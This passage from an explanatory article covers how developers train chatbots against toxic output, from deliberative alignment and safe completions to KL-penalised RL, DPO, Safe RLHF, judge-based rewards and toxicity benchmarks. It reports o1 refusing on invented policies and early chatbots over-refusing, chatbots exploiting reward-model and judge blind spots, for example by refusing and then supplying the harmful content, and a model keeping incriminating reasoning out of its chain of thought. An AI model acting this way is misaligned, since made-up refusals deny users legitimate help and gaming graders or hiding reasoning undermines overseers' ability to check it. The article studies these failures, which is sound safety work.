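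The model learns to imitate many such examples. Since the examples leave out the policy, the model has to learn what the policy says to reproduce the reasoning. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that has access to the policies. The process needs no human labels for the replies or the reasoning.

Developers could instead include the policies in every conversation. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) explain in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that this would make each reply slower, and that the model might still miss the relevant passage.

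OpenAI (2024) trained its reasoning model o1 with deliberative alignment and compared it with the older GPT-4o. On a difficult set of requests for disallowed content, 92% of o1's replies were safe, compared with 71% of GPT-4o's. On especially toxic WildChat conversations, the figures were 98% for o1 and 94.5% for GPT-4o. o1 also answered slightly more of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, at 94% compared with 92.4%. A language model graded the replies. The two chatbots differ in much more than their safety training, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment.

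A model that reasons about rules can also invent them. OpenAI used another model to check about 102,000 responses from an early version of o1, and the checker flagged 91 in which o1 had withheld information because of a policy that didn't exist. In one case, a user wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. o1 reasoned that admissions essays were a kind of assessment, decided that writing one would be cheating, and refused. Only about one response in 1,100 was flagged, but a user who receives only "I can't help with that" can't tell that the rule doesn't exist.

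Pathmanathan and Huang tested the recipe on small open-weight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which learned from the reasoning of other models. The trained models could reason about safety but still produced some of the unsafe replies they could produce before training. The researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe reply, more than half of the replies were safe. The unsafe replies also tended to be those where the model's internal activity had changed least from the original model's.

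The researchers used this pattern to pick, from the eight replies, the one whose internal activity differed most from the original model's. On three sets of harmful prompts, this reduced the rate of unsafe replies by 28% to 35% on average. It also lowered scores by about 8% on tests of mathematics and 11% on tests of general knowledge. The results may not carry over to o1, because OpenAI used a much more capable model that learned from its own reasoning, but they show that a model can learn to discuss a rule without following it reliably.

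### Rewarding the safest useful answer

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models still mostly either answered or refused, depending on what the user seemed to want. In one test, o3 gave detailed figures to a user who presented igniting a firework composition as an engineering calculation, but refused when a differently worded prompt asked for the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a method that evaluates the reply instead of the request.

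The training begins in the same way as deliberative alignment, with examples of reasoning about a policy. However, the model now learns to choose among three responses. It can answer in full, give general guidance that leaves out the harmful part, or refuse with a brief reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the reply's safety and helpfulness scores, each between 0 and 1:

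reward = safety × helpfulness

A minor violation gets a safety score between the two extremes. Four replies to the user who wants a vile message to send to a flatmate might score as follows, again with invented numbers.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vile message | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| A bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A sarcastic message with one mild insult | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
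| A firm but civil message | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Unlike with Rule Based Rewards, helpfulness can't make up for a serious violation here, but it can still make up for a mild one. If the civil message were dull and scored only 0.60 for helpfulness, the sarcastic one would score higher overall. That might be right for a joke between friends, but the outcome depends heavily on how the grader scores minor insults.

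To test the method, OpenAI's researchers trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, covering wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private information. On prompts with unclear intent, the safe-completion model gave safe replies more often. On openly malicious prompts, the two models were similarly safe overall, though the safe-completion model did better on hate speech and slightly worse on wrongdoing. The safe-completion model's unsafe replies were also less severe.

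The largest gain was in helpfulness on malicious prompts, where safe replies scored more than one point higher on a four-point scale. Much of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2 and a concrete alternative 3. A model trained to add alternatives was therefore bound to score higher than one trained to refuse. The scale doesn't measure whether someone who wanted an insult values the alternative.

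Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared replies to 2,000 prompts, using their own judgement of safety. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, compared with 87% of those from the model trained to refuse. They found the safe completion more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other reply more helpful in 30%. All the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, so the ratings provide no evidence about insults or hate speech.

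### AI feedback in the models of 2026

OpenAI introduced safe-completions in all its GPT-5 models in 2025 and still uses the idea to describe and test newer models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says that reasoning allows the models to follow specific guidelines and policies. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats this and makes the "safe completion rate" its main safety measure. Despite its name, the rate only measures whether a response or action breaks a policy. OpenAI tests separately for needless refusals, and reports that GPT-6 Astra is also less likely than earlier models to add judgemental caveats, the fault that Mu's team wrote a proposition to detect.

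Anthropic still combines AI feedback with the judgements of paid raters. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work, similar in direction to OpenAI's, on replies that explain a refusal and offer a safe alternative. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive by adjusting the model's internal activity as the model writes.

### The grader's errors

Human raters' random mistakes partly cancel out, but a single grader model tends to repeat its own. If it mistakes a friendly greeting in a minority dialect for an insult, it will probably do so every time. The chatbot would then learn to avoid the dialect, much as earlier detoxification methods made models worse at handling it. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that moving safety feedback from people to language models could magnify the models' biases. They recommend measuring those biases and using human data alongside the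 grader.

The researchers' own figures show that an average accuracy of 94% isn't enough reassurance. Before any replies were scored, an automatic system decided which prompts the chatbot should answer. Human labels agreed with it on only 85% of the prompts it put in that group. Some of the disagreements may be human mistakes, but in the others the reward would have pushed the chatbot towards the wrong kind of response, however accurately the grader scored the reply.

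When Mu's team tried smaller, weaker graders, the chatbot stayed about as safe but needlessly refused more requests. A developer who measured only harmful output would have missed the extra refusals.

Errors are also hard to find if the same model is used to train and test the chatbot. Pathmanathan and Huang used one safety classifier to filter the training examples, provide the reward and judge the results, so any kind of insult it failed to recognise would have gone unnoticed at all three stages. Mu's automatic tests reused the propositions from training, which is why the separate human ratings matter. Reinforcement learning makes these errors more serious because it steers the chatbot towards whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

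thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, raises a broader version of this objection. If a model helps to judge its own outputs during training, an early mistake can become fixed and then spread. People check the finished model, but thezvi expects them to catch roughly the same problems that existing methods already catch. Even so, thezvi considers deliberative alignment effective for the narrower task of making a model follow a content policy. For toxic output, where people can read a sample of replies and recognise many of the failures, the objection carries less weight than it does for a model that might deceive its testers.

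### Who decided

AI feedback can also make it harder to see whose values a chatbot follows. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that the method further automates decisions and may obscure them. They had chosen their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group of people should develop later versions.

They respond that ordinary RLHF is no more transparent, since nobody can read and summarise the tens of thousands of labels used to train its preference model. With a short list of principles, people can at least read what the developer is aiming for.

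This is a good argument for writing the rules down, but we learn less from it about how a grader applies them. Graders looking for the "less harmful" reply could reach very different verdicts on the same ethnic joke. Anthropic's researchers hoped that written reasoning would make those verdicts easier to understand, but they found that many of their model's critiques were inaccurate even when the revision was an improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A written explanation may therefore be a poor account of why a model accepted or rejected a reply.

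The defence also depends on whether outsiders can read the rules. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec but describes the policies used in deliberative alignment as internal. A user who receives a refusal can't easily tell whether the model applied one of these policies correctly, misread it or made one up.

Mu and colleagues offered more to check by releasing their code and the grader's instructions for every proposition, and by reporting the grader's accuracy on each one. An outsider can run the grader on jokes, slurs or dialects that the researchers never considered and see where it goes wrong. The content policy was only an example, however, and they left the question of who should write a real one outside the scope of their work.

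## Training the chatbot against the reward

Once a reward can rank replies, the developer still has to train the chatbot to make high-scoring ones more likely, whether the scores come from raters, a rule model or a grader. The usual method is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which keeps the chatbot close to its starting model. The training objective has an exact mathematical solution, so developers can calculate how much a given reward should reduce toxic replies.

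### What the training aims for

The developer looks for the policy that gives the highest value of:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The calculation divides each reply's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over many replies written by the policy. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours replies that were unlikely under the starting model. The weight β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model scores the finished reply and the penalty is spread over its tokens.

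According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty not only keeps the replies varied but also keeps the policy writing the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all replies add up to 1. The formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows steeply with its reward.

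If every polite reply to the user with the untidy flatmate scores one point higher than every insulting one, then with β = 0.2, training divides the odds of an insult by e^5, or about 148. If the starting model insults the flatmate 1% of the time, the odds of an insult are 1 to 99. Training reduces them to 1 to about 14,700, so an insult appears in 0.007% of replies.

Now suppose the user sets up a scene from a play in which two flatmates trade abuse, and the starting model would continue with an insult 99% of the time. The same factor of 148 turns odds of 99 to 1 into odds of 99 to 148, so the trained chatbot still writes an insult 40% of the time.

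It stops at 40% because going further would increase the penalty more than the reward. If an insult earns 0 and a polite reply earns 1, the unchanged starting model has an objective value of 0.01. A policy that never insulted anyone would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.92, for a value of 0.08. At 40%, the reward is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.42, which gives the highest possible value, 0.18.

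The weight makes a great difference, as the table shows for the same one-point gap.

| Weight β | Odds of an insult fall by a factor of | 1% becomes | 99% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.37% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.14% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.007% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.00005% | 0.4% |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model supplies a prior probability for each reply and the reward acts as evidence that revises it. A determined user who rewrites the request as a play changes the prior but not the evidence.

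That comparison optimistically assumes the reward gap stays at one point in both conversations. The reward model may have been trained on few plays, or may have learned that raters like a reply that stays in character. If the gap shrinks to half a point, the insult appears 89% of the time instead of 40%. If the reward model scores the insult higher than the polite reply, training makes insults more common.

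The formula also describes an end point that real training may never reach. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that practical algorithms only approximate this objective. For Anthropic's assistant, Bai and colleagues set the weight at 0.001, which would make the factor for a one-point gap e^1000 and eliminate insults in both conversations, but no training run gets that far. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than a tenth of a point, and they thought it might be unnecessary. With a weight this small, when the developer stops training probably matters more than the penalty.

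### Sparrow's practice conversations

Glaese and colleagues first fine-tuned Chinchilla on replies that raters had preferred and on Sparrow's side of probing conversations in which it broke no rule. They then trained the resulting model with reinforcement learning. At each step, Sparrow received an unfinished conversation and wrote the next statement, which the reward models scored.

Some of the conversations opened with a question from ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Others were real conversations with raters, both friendly and adversarial, which the researchers cut off at a random point for Sparrow to continue. A third group opened with questions that Chinchilla had generated to provoke bad replies.

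The rest came from self-play, in which Sparrow wrote the user's lines as well as its own. If a statement had the right format and scored above a minimum, the program added it to the conversation and put the longer conversation back in the pool, up to a limit of 12 statements. A single opening question could grow into a long exchange without a rater. Only Sparrow's own replies earned rule scores, so rudeness in the simulated user's lines was not penalized. But those lines earned a reward for being what raters preferred, not for provoking bad replies, and a real attacker would probably try harder to provoke them. Glaese and colleagues suggest training a group of simulated users to look for different weaknesses in future work.

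The learning algorithm is advantage actor-critic (A2C). The policy, or actor, chooses tokens, and a value function, or critic, estimates at each token what score the finished reply will get. The advantage is the actual score minus this estimate. Training makes the chosen token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.3 for Sparrow's answer to the flatmate question. Sparrow writes "Tell him he is a filthy pig", which scores −0.5. The advantage for "filthy" is −0.8, so training strongly lowers the probability of that word. After "filthy", the critic's estimate drops to perhaps −0.4, so "pig" gets an advantage of only −0.1. The harmless words at the start of the sentence also get −0.8, but they appear in many polite replies too, so over thousands of samples the increases and decreases in their probability largely cancel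 out.

This training takes a lot of computing power. Sparrow's ran five large models at once: the policy with its critic, the frozen starting model and the reward models. To fit them into memory, Glaese and colleagues trained only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and shared the rest between the models. They still needed 64 of Google's specialised TPU machines.

Sparrow's training used a KL weight of 0.2, as in the flatmate example, but its reward averaged the scores for 23 rules. A very clear breach of one rule lowered that average by only about 0.22. If the formula held exactly, the breach alone would cut the odds of the reply by a factor of three, not 148. Any further reduction would have to come from the preference model also giving the reply a low score.

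Many other projects, including Anthropic's, use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a related algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy. Training on some of the chatbot's own replies makes it worse. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how each training sample would affect the final model so that the damaging ones could be dropped. In a test on reducing toxicity, this filter trained the model faster than standard PPO and produced a better final result.

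### Rewards, rules and attacks

Glaese and colleagues also trained several versions of the policy to see which parts of the training mattered. The versions differed in whether the reward used preferences alone or preferences plus rules, and in whether the practice conversations included adversarial ones from raters and from Chinchilla. They switched off web search and reranking so that neither could affect the comparison. Raters then tried to make each version break a rule, and other comparisons measured how often people preferred its replies to those of Chinchilla given only a written example of good dialogue.

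Training on preferences alone made people like the chatbot's replies much more, but it also made the chatbot break rules more often. Adding either the rule rewards or the adversarial conversations lowered the violation rate under adversarial probing. The version with both had the lowest rate, and people still preferred it to the untrained model by a wide margin.

The rule reward and the adversarial openings seem to solve different problems. A rule reward can only discourage insults that the chatbot writes during training, and Sparrow's model seldom wrote any in ordinary conversation. Adversarial openings lead the chatbot to write insults, but without a rule reward, only the preference model's score can discourage them.

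Training on preferences alone made Sparrow break its rules more often, possibly because raters who didn't know the rules preferred replies that broke them. People like warm replies, and these can easily include claims to have feelings or to be the user's friend, which four of Sparrow's rules forbid. The violation rate combines those rules with the ones on insults and threats, so we can't tell from the experiment whether preference training made Sparrow more toxic or only friendlier than the rules allow.

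Glaese and colleagues compare their result with the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness that Bai's team measured in April 2022. Bai's team trained preference models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. A model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. This makes sense for a request such as "write something vile about my flatmate", where the reply that best does what the user asked is also the most harmful.

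The conflict affected larger models less. When the researchers gave the harm data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that a large model can first identify the kind of request and then apply the right standard.

Even so, some of their early chatbots learned harmlessness far better than helpfulness. They recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure, so they might have told someone complaining about dirty dishes to see a counsellor. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores could still improve.

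Bai's team attributed the problem to how they had collected the data. Raters had marked the more harmful of two replies, which taught the preference model what to avoid but gave it few examples of an excellent answer to a hostile user. A flat "I can't answer that" was enough for a high score, and a chatbot learns to say that much faster than it learns to be useful. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training. They wanted future raters to choose the best reply to a harmful request, so that the chatbot could learn to explain its objection and perhaps change the user's mind, a behaviour they called "hostage negotiation".

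### Simpler ways to use the same judgements

Reinforcement learning is the most demanding way to use human judgements. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Method | What training needs | Extra work for each reply to a user |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | One model and a set of good replies | None |
| Reranking | Reward models only | Write and score several replies |
| Direct preference optimisation | Policy, starting model and pairs of replies | None |
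| Reinforcement learning | Policy, critic, starting model, reward models and newly written replies | None |
| Safe RLHF | The same, plus a separate model of harm | None |

Supervised fine-tuning takes the least compute of the methods that change the chatbot itself. In Sparrow's tests, the fine-tuned model broke fewer rules under adversarial probing than the model that was only prompted with a written example of good dialogue. But the method trains only on good replies. If a rater judges a reply insulting, it is left out of the training set, so the chatbot never learns that this reply was worse than the others.

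Reranking leaves the chatbot unchanged, so making its replies safer takes extra computation each time someone uses it. For each turn, Sparrow generated eight replies and ran two web searches. People preferred replies more often with reranking, whether the underlying model had been prompted, fine-tuned or trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with reranking gave Sparrow its best results on both preference and rule violations.

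The flatmate example shows why reinforcement learning and reranking work well together. Suppose a scorer always finds a polite reply if there is one among eight independent samples. In the play, the starting model writes an insult 99% of the time, so all eight samples are insults in 92% of cases, and reranking can't help. After reinforcement learning has reduced the rate to 40%, all eight are insults in only 0.07% of cases. However, real scorers make mistakes, and if the same reward models are used for both training and reranking, reranking won't catch an insult that they scored highly during training.

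Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the reinforcement learning altogether. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works backwards. If we know how much more likely each reply has become, we can calculate the reward that would have produced the change:

reward = β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) + β × ln Z

Z is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference to predict which reply a rater will choose, so the chatbot's own probabilities can replace the reward model's scores. The developer adjusts the chatbot directly until those probabilities predict the raters' choices.

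Suppose that, partway through training with β = 0.2, the polite reply about the flatmate has become twice as likely as it was and the insulting one a quarter as likely. The ratio of their probabilities has grown by a factor of eight. The implied reward gap is 0.2 × ln 8, or 0.42, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a rater picks the polite reply. If 88% of raters actually pick it, the implied gap must reach 2, so training continues until the ratio has grown by a factor of about 22,000. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the chatbot still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov's team found that without this weighting, the chatbot's text could become incoherent.

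The researchers tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. When the models summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the best one, with a tiny fraction of the computation per reply.

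None of these tests measured toxicity. The dialogue experiment also lacked a good version of PPO for comparison, because the public model the researchers tried did no better than an ordinary language model. There is good evidence that DPO takes little compute and produces replies people like, but this study doesn't show whether it removes insults as effectively as reinforcement learning does.

DPO may handle new attacks less well than Sparrow's method, because it learns from a fixed set of replies, usually written by an earlier model. Sparrow's policy wrote new replies to new attacks throughout training, and the rule model scored each one, so a novel insult could get a low score as soon as it appeared. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO handles situations outside its training data.

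### A limit on average harm

If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, a developer who adds the two scores together has to choose how much each one counts. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adjusts that weighting during training instead. The developer sets a limit on harm, and the chatbot is trained to be as helpful as it can within that limit.

The Peking University researchers asked crowdworkers to label each reply safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then to rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model is trained to score harmful replies above zero and harmless ones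 below.

Dai's team would have liked to require a cost of zero or less for every reply. Reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. They enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that acts as a price on harm. In effect, the chatbot trains on this reward:

helpfulness − λ × harm

The penalty weight λ changes during training. While average harm is above the limit, λ rises and harmful replies lose more reward. Once average harm is safely below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. Suppose a lively but insulting reply has a helpfulness of 2.0 and a cost of 1.0, and a dull, polite one has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a cost of −1.0. At λ = 0.5, the insulting reply scores 1.5 and the polite one 1.0. If too many insulting replies push average harm over the limit, λ rises, and above 0.75 the polite reply scores higher.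 *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images as input, updates the logarithm of λ at each step, so λ can never become negative.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's replies to a set of difficult prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In human ratings, the final model also gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which is used in chess. If the scale is the usual one, people would prefer the final model's reply to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

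The multiplier doesn't explain all of this improvement. The researchers also collected new human labels in every round, and from the second round on they attacked the model and added successful attacks to the training prompts. A better idea of what λ contributed comes from a separate comparison, in which the team trained models with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the results inferior to those of Safe RLHF.

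A limit on average harm has the same weakness as Sparrow's average over rules. If 99 replies have a harm score of −1 and one vicious reply has a score of 10, the average is −0.89 and the chatbot is within the limit. Developers can demand a lower average, but many very safe replies can still offset a terrible one. The average is also only an estimate, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit. Its own method requires the limit to hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a later method called RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of its average, and SafeDPO, which pursues the same goal as Safe RLHF without reinforcement learning.

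### When the chatbot exploits the reward's mistakes

All these methods treat the scores as correct, so training makes the chatbot produce more of any kind of reply that the reward model overrates. For example, if the reward model detects crude abuse but misses polite contempt, the chatbot would learn to express contempt politely.

To look for this effect, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a preference model on each. They then trained a chatbot on one model's scores and used the other model as a check. The two sets of scores rose together at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the model used in training began scoring the chatbot higher than the independent one did. By then the chatbot was partly learning the quirks of the model it was trained on. With larger preference models, the scores diverged later. The test can underestimate the problem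 because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, so both models could share a mistake.

To fix this, the team kept collecting data. About once a week, they had crowdworkers compare replies from their newest chatbots, added the new comparisons to the old ones and retrained everything. This gave the preference model examples of the high-scoring replies it had been judging badly. To check that the improvement didn't simply come from having more data, they trained two chatbots for helpfulness on equally large datasets, one of which included replies from the updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot trained with those replies.

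The KL penalty also helps, but a large enough reward model error can outweigh it. Suppose the reward model gives three extra points to an ethnic stereotype in academic language, which the starting model would write once in a million replies. With β = 0.2, those three points multiply its odds by e^15, or about 3.3 million. If all other replies score the same, the best policy writes the stereotype 77% of the time. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds more generally that a KL penalty doesn't fix the problem when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are more common than a bell curve would predict.

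### A safety judge as the reward

By 2026 a developer could buy a ready-made judge instead of training a reward model. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot against Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a fixed yes-or-no question. They asked Jev whether a reply would meaningfully help someone cause harm, and rewarded the chatbot for a low probability. On harmless prompts, they rewarded the chatbot for not refusing. Using Jev cost about two dollars per training run.

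The chatbots trained were small models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The learning algorithm, GRPO, which has no critic, sampled eight replies to each prompt and made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The main test was HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Attack success is the share of these requests that the chatbot fulfils. The table gives the results for Llama, with two training runs for each reward.

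| Reward | HarmBench attack success | Preferred to the original Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.287 | – |
| Judge's probability | 0.040 and 0.153 | 23% and 34% |
| Judge's verdict as 0 or 1 | 0.163 and 0.167 | 28% and 34% |
| Judge's probability plus a helpfulness score | 0.017 and 0.033 | 59% and 53% |

With the helpfulness score, attack success fell from 0.287 to at most 0.033, and a language model preferred the new chatbot's ordinary answers to the original's. Qwen improved less consistently, with attack success falling from 0.240 to 0.027 in one run but only to 0.117 in the other. In the better run, it also refused 70% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 18%.

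HarmBench and the question put to Jev are both about helping people cause harm, so both might miss a gratuitous insult to a flatmate. The study is more informative about how a chatbot adapts to a judge's mistakes, and a chatbot could adapt to the mistakes of a judge of insults too.

Before training the chatbot, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. It rated 30 of them as safe with at least 93% confidence. It never rated a harmless reply as harmful with that much confidence. Developers often send a judge's uncertain cases to a stronger model, but that would miss these 30 mistakes because Jev was confident about them. The worry was that training would teach the chatbot to write the kinds of harmful replies that Jev confidently rated as safe.

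The researchers used other models to estimate how many harmful replies Jev confidently passed at different stages of training. In the main Llama run, these fell from 1.48% of replies to harmful prompts to 0.54%. They fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, though in four of them the drop was small enough to be chance. In most runs, the harm Jev detected fell even faster, so the harm it confidently passed made up a growing share of what remained. For example, if a chatbot's harmful replies fell from 100 to 20, and the ones Jev confidently passed fell from 10 to 6, users would be safer, but Jev would be missing 30% of the remaining harm instead of 10%.

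When the reward was a 0 or 1 instead of the probability, the amount of harm in the blind spot rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs, even though attack success on HarmBench still fell. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed this increase. The 0-or-1 reward gives a reply with a 45% chance of being harmful the same score as one with a 1% chance, so training doesn't favor the safer reply. It also gives all eight replies to a harmful prompt the same score 92% of the time, and the chatbot then has nothing to learn from them.

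When the researchers replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, one of their two checking models found more harm in the blind spot after training, and the other did not. Most of the disputed replies began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. A chatbot trained against insults could likewise decline to abuse the flatmate and then mention what other people might call him.

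A second judge offers less protection than one might expect because it often makes the same mistakes as the first. WildGuard missed 16 of Jev's 30 confident mistakes, and another classifier, Llama Guard 3, missed 15. If its errors had been independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. After training, two people labelled 200 of Llama's replies, and 10 that Jev had confidently passed received a final label of harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of the 10, and the far stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

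People also found these replies hard to judge. The two annotators did not agree on a harmful label for any of the 10, and their agreement across the whole sample was low (0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models used for checking also flagged seven to nine times as much harm in the blind spot as the human labels supported. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the blind spot with two other models during training and having people read a sample of the replies that the judge rated safe with high confidence.

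## Measuring toxic output in ordinary use

After training, the developer needs to know how often the chatbot still produces toxic output. In early tests, researchers gave a model the start of a text and counted the toxic continuations. Chatbots soon scored so well on these tests that they had little room to improve, so OpenAI now relies on difficult cases from real conversations and on simulations of everyday use.

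### The first comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of half-finished sentences from the web. They compared three models with 175 billion parameters: GPT-3, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and the final InstructGPT, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. Each model continued the same openings with and without an instruction to be respectful. The researchers scored the continuations with Perspective API and had people judge those for 1,729 prompts.

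When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, including requests for toxic text. This fits its training, in which raters mainly rewarded helpfulness.

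Comparing GPT-3, its supervised fine-tuned version and InstructGPT gives some idea of what reinforcement learning added, because all three come from the same family. In the automatic toxicity scores that OpenAI published with InstructGPT, where lower is better, GPT-3 scored 0.233, the fine-tuned version 0.199 and InstructGPT 0.196. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for over 90% of the improvement. Human judges even rated the fine-tuned version the least toxic of the three, though they also liked its continuations least, perhaps because many were very short or broken. These results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning itself made InstructGPT less toxic.

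In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. This ninefold drop is real progress, but we can't tell how much of it came from human feedback, because GPT-4 was a new and more capable model, and OpenAI had also changed the training data and added safety rewards to its RLHF.

Touvron and colleagues tested Llama 2 on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them prejudiced without using rude words. A classifier labeled 24.60% of the 70-billion-parameter model's outputs toxic before fine-tuning and 0.01% afterwards. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 21.25% to zero.

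Meta compared each chatbot with its own starting model, so the fall in toxic output must come from the fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuning combined example answers, RLHF with the safety reward model, and a technique that trained the chatbot to answer as if it had just been told to be safe. The task also changed from continuing text to answering it, which may explain part of the fall. A raw language model given several prejudiced statements tends to add another, whereas a chatbot treats them as a message and can object.

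A score of 0.01% leaves almost no room for a better model to show an improvement. OpenAI had the same problem with its own standard tests, which it describes as relatively saturated.

### Tests built from earlier failures

OpenAI replaced those tests with what it calls production benchmarks. It collects difficult conversations from real use, focusing on cases its existing models did not yet handle well. The new model replies to each one, and a grader checks whether the reply breaks OpenAI's content policy. The score is the share of replies that comply. OpenAI runs the tests without system-level safeguards, such as filters that block a bad reply before the user sees it, because they could hide how often the model itself breaks the policy.

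These scores reveal little about how often ordinary users see toxic output. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on harassment, so about 18% of its replies to the hard cases broke the harassment policy. OpenAI also estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies in everyday conversations would break the same policy. The rate on the hard cases is more than 300 times the everyday estimate.

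By July, the hate test was also close to saturation. OpenAI had merged it with the harassment test and reported scores of 0.982 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.000 for GPT-5.5 and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, covers the models that most ChatGPT users talk to, tested at their lowest reasoning settings. Sol scored 0.982 and the smaller Luna scored 0.965.

These scores match zero, one and two failures in a test of 57 conversations. If the test was that size, Sol missed a perfect score by one reply. Even a perfect score on 57 randomly chosen hard cases would only show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than about 5% of such cases.

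In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations, and that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about the same as their predecessors. Such comparisons can show that a new model is much worse than its predecessor, but they are less useful for finding small improvements among models that rarely fail.

A drop on a hard test may also make no visible difference in everyday use. In the August update, Sol scored 0.901 on a self-harm test with simulated users, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced. OpenAI considered the drop statistically significant but found no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users. It planned to investigate the discrepancy after launch.

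### When the grader makes the mistake

GPT-5.5's hate score in April was 0.868, worse than the 0.943 of its predecessor, GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations.

A faithful translation for the football moderator would contain the whole insult in English, so a grader that checks only for hateful language would mark it as a violation. If the developer also used this grader for training, the chatbot would learn to refuse the moderator.

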